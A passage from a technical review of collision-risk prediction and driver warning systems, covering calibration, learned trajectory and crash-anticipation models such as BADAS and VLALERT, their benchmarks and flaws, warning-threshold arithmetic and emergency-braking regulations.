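Sampling is slow, so Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, cover each vehicle with overlapping circles and integrate the probability of contact between them. The circles extend slightly beyond the vehicle, so the method tends to overestimate. They also weight each collision by its severity, using a measure such as kinetic energy. With that measure, a 5% chance of a crash at 40 mph counts twice as much as a 10% chance of one at 20 mph, because doubling the speed quadruples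 the energy.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. To measure this, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and compare each group's average probability with how often the events happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, with larger groups counting for more.

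Overconfidence can remove most of the risk calculated above. If the model gives yielding a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.7, the total falls from 0.194 to 0.049, and a system that warns at 0.10 does not warn. If the model gives turning a probability of 0.95, the total rises to 0.571, which would set off alarms for many drivers who were going to yield. Overconfidence about position also distorts the total, because too narrow a spread around the yielding path reduces its 0.02 to almost zero.

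In *CoSel* (2026), a predictor tested in simulated towns had an average calibration error of about 0.07, but larger errors at some risk levels. With added roadside sensors, predicted risks of 0.35, 0.65 and 0.75 corresponded to observed collision rates of 0.24, 0.46 and 0.57, so a warning system would sound too often in that range. Errors at the lowest predicted risks are more dangerous. When the predictor relied on the ego vehicle's own sensors, 7.1% of the paths it rated at zero risk hit another road user, and lowering the warning threshold would not catch those paths.

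Engineers can correct some of this calibration error after training by fitting a curve that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. In the lane-change study described earlier, the error was below 10% before correction, and such corrections reduced it further. But the corrections require data that resemble the traffic in which the system will run, and they cannot add a path that the decoder never produced.

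### Three warning systems, none tested with drivers

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning*, built a forward collision warning system on a learned predictor. The predictor combines graph attention between vehicles with a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order, and uses 0.8 seconds of history to forecast the next 1.2 seconds. The system then computes a risk score from the predicted gap and time to collision, the closing speed and the road curvature, and warns when the score is unusually high compared with its last 50 values.

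The team tested the model only on recorded traffic. On NGSIM, a set of recordings from two Californian motorways, its average displacement error (ADE) was 0.73 metres, against 0.75 for a model built mainly on attention and 1.26 for Social-LSTM, an older recurrent network. Its 90% prediction intervals contained the true position 91.3% of the time. Its warnings had 92.8% precision and 89.6% recall, compared with 79.3% and 74.6% for an enhanced time-to-collision (TTC) rule. Their average lead time was 2.8 seconds, compared with 2.1 for the TTC rule.

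Several of these figures are inconsistent. The FDE on NGSIM is 1.52 metres in the text but 1.61 in a table, and the ADE for German motorways is 0.42 metres in one place and 0.67 in another. A recall of 89.6% means that the system missed 10.4% of dangers, but the paper puts the share at 6.8%. A 1.2-second forecast also cannot by itself support a warning 2.8 seconds ahead, so the warnings probably depend largely on cruder parts of the risk score, such as closing speed. The error reported for the constant-speed baseline, 5.83 metres after 1.2 seconds, is also odd, because cars would typically have to be braking or accelerating at about 8 metres per second squared, as in an emergency stop, to produce it.

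Removing either of the system's two main attention modules raised ADE from 0.73 to at least 0.92 metres but left the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, unchanged at 0.912. Replacing the adaptive threshold with a fixed one cut the F1 score to 0.768. Taken at face value, these results mean that the better forecasts did not improve the warnings.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) study lane changes in *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic*. Their graph weights each pair of vehicles by mutual information, a measure of how much one vehicle's movement reveals about the other's, instead of by distance. They extracted 173 lane changes from drone recordings of one motorway on-ramp and kept a fifth of them for testing. For predictions four seconds ahead, the average displacement error (ADE) was 1.84 metres, compared with 2.49 metres for the same network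 with distance weights. The system then draws a rectangle around each predicted vehicle, extends the following vehicle's rectangle by the distance that vehicle covers in 0.6 seconds, and warns if any two rectangles overlap. It checks every nearby pair because 44% of the hazardous moments in the recordings did not involve the lane-changer's immediate neighbours.

The evidence for a safety benefit comes from 15 minutes of simulated traffic in SUMO. Some lane changes required braking harder than 3 metres per second squared without the warnings, but none did with them. However, the simulated drivers always responded to the warnings, either by adjusting their speed or by reacting in 1.3 seconds instead of 1.7. That response was built into the simulation, though it is much of what a test of a warning system needs to establish.

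*HIA-GAT* (Malazizi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2026) used only recorded traffic, again from NGSIM. Its graph network classifies each frame as risky or safe rather than forecasting paths. A frame is risky if any pair of vehicles has a TTC or post-encroachment time (PET) below a threshold. One part of the network handles vehicles in the same lane, and another handles vehicles in adjacent lanes. The table shows each model's AUC averaged over three thresholds. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random risky frame above a random safe one. Random forest, a combination of decision trees, uses only summary statistics for each frame. GraphSAGE is a simpler graph network.

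| Model | Rear-end, I-80 | Rear-end, US-101 | Lane change, I-80 | Lane change, US-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.901 | 0.940 | 0.715 | 0.745 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.814 | 0.844 | 0.810 | 0.865 |
| HIA-GAT | 0.868 | 0.858 | 0.805 | 0.873 |

Graphs help predict lane-change conflicts, where the danger depends on which two vehicles are involved, but not rear-end conflicts. The new architecture matters less than the use of graphs. HIA-GAT has the highest average AUC on both roads, 0.009 above random forest, but was the best of eight models in only one of 18 tests. The reported improvement in seven of nine settings on each road is relative to only one other graph network.

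The task is also easier than prediction. The rear-end labels come from positions and speeds in the same frame, so the network learns to approximate a TTC that a computer could calculate directly. The team's description suggests that it split the frames randomly between training and testing. If so, many test frames were a tenth of a second away from a training frame, which would inflate every model's score.

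### Will the pedestrian cross?

Pedestrians can stop or turn within a step, so many researchers predict only whether a person will cross in front of the vehicle, rather than the person's full path. The two main datasets are PIE, with six hours of dashcam video from Toronto, and JAAD, with 346 short clips from North America and Europe. In the standard test, a model receives about half a second of video and predicts whether the person will cross one to two seconds later.

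*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) reports 91% accuracy on the full JAAD set, with 74% precision and 78% recall. This means about a quarter of the model's predictions that someone would cross were wrong, and it missed more than a fifth of the people who crossed. The figures also imply that only about 18% of the cases were crossings, so a program that always predicted "not crossing" would be right about 82% of the time.

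Even these scores may be too high, because researchers usually train and test on the same dataset, and many models do much worse on another (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026). In *TrajFusionNet+*, Landry and Akhloufi train on PIE and JAAD together and test on each separately, which is an improvement but still does not test a model on an unfamiliar dataset.

The standard forecast horizon is also too short. Vinkestijn and You (2026) calculate in *GLANCE-LT* that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds between 30 and 70 km/h. Only 14 of the 40 papers they reviewed tested forecasts beyond two seconds. One earlier model's F1 score fell from 0.84 for one-second forecasts to 0.61 for four-second forecasts.

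Their analysis of PIE helps to explain the drop. Four seconds before the event, 38% of pedestrians who later crossed were moving towards the road, but so were 30% of those who did not cross. Head direction was more informative, since 73% of crossers had turned their heads towards the road, against 37% of the others. But if one pedestrian in five crosses, a turned head alone raises the probability of crossing only from 20% to 33%.

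Vinkestijn and You therefore instruct a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to check seven cues, including gaze, traffic lights and whether other people are crossing. They average its answer with a conventional motion-based model's. On PIE, the combination beat the best retrained rival at three seconds by 0.02 in AUC and 0.05 in F1. On JAAD, which they had not used for training, the vision-language model alone reached an AUC of 0.63 at four seconds. The best rival reached 0.56, and most rivals did worse than chance. Even 0.63 is too low to justify braking. The model also has 32 billion parameters and ran on a data-centre chip.

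## Can a model predict a crash directly from video?

The methods described so far first work out where each road user is and how fast it is moving. Accident anticipation skips that step. A model takes in the latest dashcam video, typically one or two seconds of it, and outputs the probability that a crash is about to happen. It repeats this several times a second, and an alarm sounds when the probability passes a threshold. The system needs only one cheap camera, so owners could add it to cars already on the road, but its output contains no distance or speed that an engineer could check against a measurement.

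These models learn from videos of crashes and ordinary driving. The usual method labels every frame of a crash video 1 and every frame of a safe video 0, and gives less weight to frames long before the crash. In *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025) object that this marks many moments as dangerous when nothing is wrong yet. Their model outputs 20 scores, one for a crash at each 0.1-second step from 0.1 to 2.0 seconds ahead. In training, only the score for the actual time of the crash is labelled 1.

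Older models detected each vehicle in the frame and analysed it separately. Newer ones often start from a video foundation model, a large network that has already learned general patterns of motion from unlabelled video. *VAGNet* (Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, 2026) uses one to process the whole frame. It needs about 102 billion operations per frame, compared with 149 to 263 billion in an average scene for the other models, and was more accurate on all four datasets tested.

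### How researchers score the predictions

Suppose a test has two crash clips and four safe ones, and the model's scores rank them, from most to least risky, as crash, safe, crash, safe, safe, safe. A threshold that catches only the first crash has a precision of 100%. A threshold low enough to catch both also sets off one false alarm, so precision drops to 67%. Average precision (AP) weights each precision by the recall gained at that step:

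AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83

The area under the curve (AUC), used earlier for the graph networks, is measured on a plot of recall against the false-alarm rate. It equals the share of crash-safe pairs in which the crash clip scores higher, which here is seven of eight, or 0.875. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 whatever the share of crash clips in the test, but their AP roughly equals that share. An AP of 0.9 is therefore much better than chance if half the clips are crashes, but barely better if 89% are.

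Mean time to accident measures how early the alarm comes. Researchers take the time from the first frame that passes the alarm threshold to the crash, then average it over crash videos and usually over thresholds as well. A long time doesn't by itself show that a model predicts crashes well, because a program that sounded an alarm on the first frame of every video would get the longest time possible. Two older models, DSTA and UString, came close to doing this in a test reported in *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025). On clips of about 10 seconds, their mean times were 9.8 and 9.1 seconds, but their AUCs were 0.54 and 0.48, about the same as chance.

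Zhao and colleagues correct for this by counting only alarms that come after annotators first noticed something abnormal. The best possible mean on CAP, a collection of 11,727 crash videos, is then 1.86 seconds. Their model reached 0.86 seconds with the false-alarm rate limited to 10%. Their results in the table show how much the limit changes the model's recall on CAP, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to that limit.

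| Limit on false alarms | 0.5–1.0 s before the crash | 1.0–1.5 s before | 1.5–2.0 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% | 72% |
| 10% | 67% | 40% | 21% |
| 1% | 34% | 9% | 2% |

Even the 1% limit on false alarms is loose. Each safe sample lasts half a second, so false alarms on 1% of them would come about once a minute if spread evenly, which is roughly the rate Zhao and colleagues consider unacceptable. At that limit, the model detects almost nothing early enough for a driver to react.

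### Other people's crashes

Most published results come from a few public datasets. DAD has 1,750 five-second clips from Taiwan. Of these, 620 contain an accident, which always happens in the last ten frames. DADA-2000 has about 2,000 crash videos, and DoTA has 4,990 videos of crashes and other traffic anomalies.

Drivers need warnings about crashes that involve their own vehicle, but a dashcam also records other people's crashes. Goldshmidt and colleagues reviewed the three test sets by hand and left out a few clips in which the crash happened within the first two seconds.

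| Dataset | Crashes involving the ego vehicle | Other crashes | Share not involving it | Clips of normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 13 | 150 | 92% | 301 |
| DADA-2000 | 75 | 51 | 40% | 0 |
| DoTA | 327 | 255 | 44% | 0 |

Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, who are independent of the BADAS team, also note that most accidents in the DAD dataset do not involve the ego vehicle, the one carrying the camera. A model trained on such data learns to raise the same alarm for a crash two lanes away as for one straight ahead.

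Two of the datasets, DADA-2000 and DoTA, contain no normal driving, so measuring false alarms on them required adding safe clips. The BADAS team took these from the opening seconds of videos in which the danger appeared late, but got only 38 for DADA-2000 and 40 for DoTA. With DoTA's 327 crashes and 40 safe clips, random scores have an AP of about 0.89, so UString's AP of 0.90 is barely better than chance. Its AUC of 0.54 is also close to the chance level of 0.5.

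The datasets also define the start of danger differently, so lead times measured from their labels are not comparable. DAD uses the start of abnormal behaviour, DoTA uses the moment a crash seems inevitable, and DADA-2000 uses the first appearance of the other vehicle, which may be long before anything goes wrong.

A fourth dataset, CCD, has a different flaw. Its crash clips are mostly low-quality YouTube videos, while its normal clips are sharp recordings from another collection. Many models reach an AP above 99% on it, but Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan think the models are probably recognising the video quality.

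### The Nexar dataset and the first BADAS

Nexar, a company that sells dashcams and driving data, released a dataset meant to avoid these problems. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes 1,500 clips of about 40 seconds each: 400 of collisions, 350 of near-collisions and 750 of normal driving. Every collision or near-collision involves the car carrying the dashcam. Hard braking or sudden acceleration triggered all the recordings, including those of normal driving.

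The dataset includes only events with cars or trucks in which the impact was, or would have been, at the front of the ego vehicle. It leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, animals and stationary objects. For each event, ten annotators marked the earliest moment at which an attentive person could recognise the danger. Moura and colleagues used the second-latest of the ten marks, which on average came 1.6 seconds before the event.

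The test set has 1,344 clips of about 10 seconds, cut from 568 videos to end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event. Clips ending 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event were included only if the annotators had already recognised the danger by then. The test therefore measures whether a model can match an attentive person, but not whether it can detect danger sooner. In some clips the driver may also have begun to brake before the clip ends, which would give the model a clue that is useless for a warning.

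The BADAS study asked ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates when they would have started to act. Across 726 collisions, the median was 1.70 seconds before impact, and 90% of the times were between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds. If a warning came at the median moment and the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond, as in this report's opening example, only 0.2 seconds would remain for braking, so automatic braking could use such a prediction much better than a driver could.

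BADAS is built on V-JEPA2, a video foundation model from Meta that learned by predicting an abstract description of each hidden part of a video rather than its pixels. BADAS divides 16 frames into 2,048 small blocks of space and time, and V-JEPA2 turns each block into 1,024 numbers. Another layer combines the blocks, weighting some more than others, and a small network converts the result into a collision probability. Retraining V-JEPA2 on crash videos helped most, raising AP from 0.71 to 0.93. The added layers raised it only to 0.94.

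BADAS-Open was trained on the 1,500 public videos and BADAS-1.0 on 40,000 private ones. These are their results on the Nexar test set, where random scores would have an AP of about 0.5:

| Model | AP | AUC | Mean time to accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| UString | 0.48 | 0.48 | 9.1 s |
| DSTA | 0.53 | 0.54 | 9.8 s |
| FCW baseline | 0.58 | 0.64 | 8.7 s |
| BADAS-Open | 0.86 | 0.88 | 4.9 s |
| BADAS-1.0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 3.9 s |

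The forward collision warning (FCW) baseline is an open-source program that detects objects and lanes with one camera and warns when an object is closer than a set distance. It is not a carmaker's product, although the paper sometimes calls it commercial. It has no radar and, as described, does not calculate closing speed. The result is therefore not evidence that BADAS is better than the warning system in a new car.

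BADAS also does less well by the standard the team applies to its rivals. The team considers alarms more than 3.47 seconds before impact likely to be reactions to normal traffic, but the mean warning times of both versions of BADAS are longer than that. The mean covers many thresholds, including very low ones. At a threshold of 80%, BADAS-Open's median warning time was 3.0 seconds, still well ahead of the human annotators.

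Nexar employees ran the BADAS study, so independent results on the same data are valuable. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan's model had an average precision (AP) of 0.81. In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) obtained an AP of 0.75 from a standard video model after brief training. These results support the finding that a second or two of video contains information about an imminent crash. But when Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan ran UString on the Nexar data, its AP was 0.73, compared with 0.48 in the BADAS study. The two set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that much of BADAS's lead came from training on suitable videos rather than from a better design. Goldshmidt and colleagues make a similar argument about the importance of data.

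### BADAS-2.0 and BADAS-3.0

BADAS-1.0 was weak on rare dangers such as animals. To find more examples, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Beep*, ran it on millions of unlabelled drives and had people check the clips it rated as risky. This method would miss crashes that BADAS-1.0 failed to recognise, so the researchers also searched Nexar's archive for particular situations, such as snow or junctions at night. The training set for BADAS-2.0 grew to 178,500 labelled videos.

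The team also built a test of 888 clips in ten groups, including pedestrians, cyclists, animals, fog and snow. The share of events detected in advance rose from 85.5% with BADAS-1.0 to 91.3% with BADAS-2.0. Animals remained the hardest group, at 78.9%. On the Nexar test set, average precision rose only from 0.925 to 0.940, but the false-positive rate fell from 10.9% to 4.6%.

BADAS-1.0 took 2.5 seconds to process each two-second window, which is far too slow for a warning. BADAS-2.0 takes 41 milliseconds on Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer designed for vehicles and robots, and its smallest version takes 6 milliseconds. The team made the smaller versions by distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a large one's outputs.

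The smallest version has nearly the same AP as the full model (0.933), but its false-positive rate is 12.2%, almost three times the full model's. AP depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when more or fewer of them pass a fixed threshold. When Zhou removed parts of a video model, the scores similarly shifted before their ranking got much worse. Engineers who compress a model would therefore have to set its threshold again.

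The smallest version also warned earlier on average, 1.46 seconds before the event compared with 1.31 for the full model. Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute this to the small model missing sudden events, which allow little warning, because the average leaves out missed events. This can't fully explain the difference, because the small model's average is still slightly longer (1.25 seconds against 1.20) if each missed event counts as zero seconds. The small model probably also raises alarms more readily.

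*BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) combines crash prediction with path planning in a one-billion-parameter model. The model estimates the car's speed, collision risk and six possible future paths from two seconds of video. Its risk estimator learned largely from BADAS-2.0's outputs and is only slightly better than BADAS-2.0, with an AP of 0.949 on the Nexar test set. Scores are not comparable across the three BADAS papers, because the same model can score very differently in each. For example, BADAS-Open's AP on DAD was 0.66 in October 2025 but 0.893 in November 2026, presumably because the evaluation method had changed.

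The more useful advance is a new test built from real collisions and near-misses in the Nexar test videos. The team ended each clip at the last moment when the driver could have avoided the collision, then paired 89 of these clips with an earlier clip from the same video, before the hazard was visible. To pass a pair, a model has to plan a path that avoids the hazard in the later clip without braking hard or swerving in the earlier one. A program that always brakes avoided 98 of 100 collisions but failed 93% of the hazard-free clips, so a model can't do well by treating every scene as dangerous. BADAS-3.0 passed 39% of the pairs, compared with 18% for the best rival and 45% for the recorded drivers. The test is limited because other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the model does, and because the clips come from the company whose data trained BADAS-3.0.

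All this work has commercial interests behind it. Nexar merged with the fleet-safety company Nauto, and the combined business has operated as Empiric Earth since September 2026, according to Automotive Fleet (2026). Nauto lists carmakers, developers of automated vehicles and insurers among the customers for Nexar's data and models. In March, Vay (2026), which runs remotely driven cars, announced a partnership to build BADAS into its fleet.

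### Explaining an alarm

A driver can't tell where to look from a risk score alone. BADAS-2.0 can also produce a heatmap in which the parts of the image with the largest attention weights are brightest. Nexar's team checked whether the brightest point was inside the danger area that people had marked. The point was inside that area in 52% of clips for the full model and 72% for a smaller version, compared with 11.5% for a random point.

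BADAS-Reason is a vision-language model that receives the frame with the highest risk, with a box around the area BADAS attended to. It writes one sentence about the hazard and a command of two to four words. Training on several thousand labelled frames raised the share of commands that exactly matched the human label from 12.2% to 43.6%. Exact matching is a strict standard, since it would count "brake now" and "brake immediately" as different. But the explanation comes from a second model that is given only one frame and a box, so it can be plausible without being the reason BADAS raised the alarm.

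General-purpose models that interpret video could in principle both predict a crash and explain the prediction. In the BADAS-3.0 comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AP of 0.54 on the Nexar test set, barely above chance, and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 improved from 0.69 to 0.89 after training on crash videos. Both are small or older models. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports low scores for recognising unusual events, including 7% for near-misses and 22% for the ego vehicle hitting a crossing pedestrian.

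A fairer test is whether a model warns at the right moment without a prompt. Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 video assistants this way in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, using Nexar clips for the accident task. Each second, the model received a new frame and had to warn or stay silent. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, responded in 63 of 100 danger periods. Qwen2.5-VL-3B warned too often, giving three or more warnings in 53 of the 100 periods. Two models designed to speak without being asked warned too rarely, with JoyVL missing 79 periods and MMDuet2 missing all 100.

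The scoring is lenient about timing. A correct warning loses only 5% of its credit for each second of error, so a warning that comes 1.7 seconds late, at about the moment of impact in a typical crash, keeps 92%. Cui and colleagues report one score that credits early warnings and another that gives them nothing. Further training raised a small model's score from 42 to 88 on the first but only from 31 to 33 on the second, so the model mainly learned to warn earlier. Whether it would also warn in safe traffic is unknown. MMDuet2 never issued a warning and scored zero on the accident task, which implies that the task had no crash-free clips, where silence would have been correct.

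Another approach is to generate videos of what might happen next and count how many contain a collision. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), 86% of the videos generated from half a second before a real crash contained a collision, compared with 8% of those generated from routine driving. Half a second is too late to warn a driver, and a system that braked for every generated collision would often brake unnecessarily.

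### From clips to a day's driving

Offline scores are good evidence of which of two models ranks the same clips better, but they don't reliably indicate how often either would give a driver false alarms. Half the Nexar test clips lead to a collision or near-collision. These events are much rarer in ordinary driving, so precision would be far lower on the road, as with the 100-car recordings.

BADAS-2.0's false-positive rate of 4.6% cannot be converted into alarms per hour either. It comes from one two-second window per clip, but a system that runs eight times a second processes 28,800 overlapping windows an hour, each of which could set off an alarm. Running BADAS-2.0 through the whole of each Nexar clip lowered its AP from 0.940 to 0.876. But the normal clips come from recordings triggered by sharp braking or acceleration, so quiet motorway driving might produce fewer alarms. Nobody can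 tell from the published figures which of these opposing biases is larger.

To measure false alarms directly, researchers would run the model at a fixed threshold on thousands of hours of continuous ordinary driving and count the alarms. They would then measure recall on crashes at the same threshold. Nexar has the recordings to do this, since its cameras capture more than 100 million miles of driving a month, but its papers report false alarms per clip instead.

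## When should a system warn, and what should it advise?

A predictor outputs a probability, so the system needs a threshold above which it warns the driver. The right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed warning.

### The warning threshold

Let p be the probability of a collision if nobody acts. Let B be the benefit of a needed warning, meaning the harm it prevents on average, and C the cost of a needless one, such as annoyance, a startled swerve or lost trust. Warning is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

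p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

If a needed warning does 50 times as much good as a needless one does harm, then C = 1, B = 50 and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The oncoming car at the junction, with a collision probability of 19%, would easily trigger a warning. A threshold of 10% implies that a needed warning does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm.

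B covers only the harm that the warning prevents. If half the drivers would react too late, B drops from 50 to 25 and the threshold rises to 3.8%. C depends on what the system does. If a needless hard stop is ten times as bad as a needless beep, the threshold for braking is 10/60, or 17%, with B at 50.

Nobody can measure B and C precisely, but safety ratings have begun to account for C. Australia's programme now penalises cars with intrusive or poorly calibrated systems, according to CarExpert's *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here*.

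### Why most alarms are needless

Suppose one second of driving in 100,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that a detector checks every second, catches 99% of the dangerous seconds and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, it gives on average about one correct warning and 100 false alarms, so about 1% of its warnings are correct.

With B = 50 and C = 1, this detector does more harm than good, because its warnings produce about 50 units of benefit and 100 of cost. It would break even if its false-alarm rate fell to 0.05%. For half its alarms to be right, the rate would have to fall to 0.001%.

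Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same argument before such systems were common. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings, and drivers may start to ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites work from 1985 in which a person and an alarm together did better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate was fairly low.

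Real warnings fit this pattern. *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context* examined more than 2,000 forward collision warnings (FCWs) from ordinary driving in two modern vehicles. Analysts who watched the video judged a crash "possible and imminent" in only nine cases, less than half a percent of the warnings.

The other warnings were not necessarily errors, since many were probably nuisance alarms, which concern a real object or conflict that the driver is already handling. A warning can also be useful well before a crash is imminent. In a truck study for NHTSA, researchers found no rear-end crash of the relevant kind in over 3 million miles, yet the most urgent alerts tended to come when the driver needed to act. Counting only warnings of imminent crashes as correct therefore makes a system look worse than it is.

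### How designers reduce needless alarms

A persistence check holds back the alarm until several measurements in a row indicate danger. If the false alarms in the example were independent, two in a row would happen about once in a million seconds. But they are rarely independent, because if a radar system detects a metal sign as a stopped car, it will probably do so again in the next measurement. Waiting for a second measurement also delays the alarm by 0.05 seconds for a sensor that measures 20 times a second, and by one second for a model that runs once a second.

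Adaptive thresholds change with the situation or the driver. Hu and colleagues' system, described earlier, compares each risk score with recent ones. Other designs use a camera that follows the driver's eyes. A Volpe Center report describes using the driver's visual attention either to cut nuisance alerts or to warn a distracted driver sooner. This fits the formula because B is small for an attentive driver, who would probably have reacted anyway.

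Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, now accepts this approach. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) allows later warnings for attentive drivers, and in some cases none. If the driver monitoring fails or the driver turns it off, the system must return to its normal sensitivity within a second.

Designers can also suppress a warning when the driver is already braking or steering away. The driver may be braking too gently, so the system has to keep checking whether the braking is enough. If it isn't, automatic emergency braking (AEB) can add braking force without another alarm.

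### VLALERT and the option to wait

The threshold formula assumes that a system must warn now or never, but a system can often wait for better information. Suppose p is 5%, B is 50 and C is 1. Warning now has an expected value of 0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 1 = 1.55. If another half-second would settle whether the danger is real, and a warning would then still have a benefit of 40, waiting has an expected value of 0.05 × 40 = 2.0, so the system should wait. If the delay cut the benefit to 20, the expected value of waiting would be only 1.0, and the system should warn immediately.

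*Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) presents VLALERT, a system that includes waiting as an explicit option. Once a second, it chooses whether to stay silent, observe or alert. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters receives eight video frames and writes a short note about the hazards in each. One smaller network estimates the danger and another selects the action, both using the model's internal representations of the notes rather than their text.

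The action also determines which frames the model receives next. After "silent", the frames are widely spaced to show context. After "alert", they are close together to show fast movement, and after "observe", they are a mixture of both. The driver hears an alarm only after two "alert" decisions in a row, and the system then gives no new alarm for three seconds.

Wang and colleagues pooled the four dashcam datasets from the previous section (Nexar, DoTA, DAD and DADA-2000) into 6,406 training clips and 1,219 validation clips. They generally treated the last five seconds before a crash or other event as the alert period. VLALERT flagged danger in 88.4% of the validation videos that contained an event, but only 18.8% of the seconds it flagged fell within the alert period.

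The paper's other figures imply that about 12% of the seconds were in that period, so a program that always alerted would have a precision of 12%. They also imply that VLALERT flagged about 71% of the dangerous seconds and 41% of the safe ones. These figures appear to be from before the two-in-a-row rule was applied, which would remove some of the alarms. Even so, a system that flags so many safe seconds is far from ready for use in a car.

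The closest competing method, which the paper calls Open-BADAS, had almost the same recall (88.2%) and precision (18.4%). But Wang and colleagues trained only its final layers and left the underlying video model, V-JEPA2, unchanged. Most of the original BADAS's accuracy came from retraining V-JEPA2, so this comparison does not fairly test the original system. They also tuned every method's threshold on the same validation clips they used to report results.

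The evidence for the "observe" action is limited. Only 5% of the training seconds had that label, and nearly all of those came from DoTA. When the researchers relabelled them "silent", average precision fell from 0.184 to 0.175 and the F1 score was almost unchanged (0.256 to 0.255).

Another test used 221 clips from cars under partial automation, in which the driver took control because of a hazard. VLALERT alerted in the last five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of the clips, compared with 74.2% for the rival. However, every clip contains a takeover, so a program that always alerted would score 100%. A program that alerted at random in 41% of seconds would alert at least once in 93% of five-second periods, or in about 45% if two alerts in a row were required. The reported F1 score of 0.686 is also puzzling, because there can be no false alarms without safe clips. VLALERT alerted at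 some point before the takeover in 94.1% of clips, which would give an F1 of 0.97.

### Early, late and staged warnings

An early warning gives the driver more time but relies on a less certain forecast. Many designers therefore use stages, with a mild signal when danger is possible and a loud one when the driver must act. A small icon does little harm when it appears unnecessarily, so it can have a lower threshold.

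Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, tested staged warnings on 24 students in a driving simulator. The early alert came when time to collision (TTC) fell to 5.4 seconds, and the late one at 2.4 seconds. The early alert was either a general icon or a frame around the hazard on the screen. Each student faced two hazards with each set-up while doing distracting tasks, such as reading a map.

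| Set-up | Events that reached the late threshold (of 48) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 22 | 2 |
| Late alert only | 23 | 3 |
| Early icon, then late alert | 20 | 2 |
| Early frame around the hazard, then late alert | 12 | 1 |

The early icon made little difference, but the frame roughly halved the number of events that became urgent. This suggests that drivers benefited more from knowing where to look than from the extra time alone. The differences in collisions were not statistically significant.

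Each student had only two needless early alerts, so the experiment barely tested the main drawback of warning early. Familiarity with the alerts may matter too. Before the main test, Jones had the students face one hazard without telling them about the alerts. Those who got an early alert tended to react later than those who got only the late one, and the early-alert group had all three collisions.

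*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) tested a smell as the first stage of a takeover warning. When the smell came three seconds before the audible takeover request, drivers took control 2.1 seconds after the sound, compared with 3.8 seconds for sound alone. Measured from the smell, though, the response took 5.1 seconds. These averages come from six and nine responses, respectively. Drivers crashed in three of eight runs with the early smell and six of 12 without it. There is too little data to rank the designs.

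### When the car brakes by itself

Braking is the last stage. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/00* (2021) includes a United Nations regulation that requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. If the system can't predict the collision that early, it must warn the driver by the time it brakes. The system must demand a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared, and the driver can override it by steering or pressing the accelerator hard.

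Drivers often need longer than 0.8 seconds to respond to a warning. Some Euro NCAP warning tests represent the driver's response with a robot that brakes 1.2 seconds after the alert. A car that only just met the UN timing rule would therefore usually start braking before its driver did.

In the United States, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires that the car not touch the target in the tests, but leaves the manufacturer to decide when and how hard the car brakes.

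One reason to delay braking is that the driver may be about to steer around the obstacle. Braking distance (v² / 2d, as in the stopping-distance rule) grows with the square of the speed. But to move sideways by a distance w at lateral acceleration a, a car needs √(2w/a) seconds, whatever its speed. With d = 8 metres per second squared, w = 2 metres and a = 5, the last chance to swerve around a stopped car comes 0.89 seconds before impact. (This ignores the time needed to turn the wheel and straighten the car.)

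At 10 metres per second (22 mph), the system can wait until a swerve is no longer possible and still stop in time, because braking can start as late as 0.63 seconds before impact. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), braking must start 1.9 seconds before impact. A system that waited until a swerve was no longer possible, at 0.89 seconds, would hit the stopped car at about 49 mph. To prevent high-speed crashes, AEB has to brake while the driver could still steer away, which means more needless braking. Euro NCAP therefore requires manufacturers to document that false activations are rare if AEB cuts a car's speed by more than 35 km/h.

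### What a system can advise

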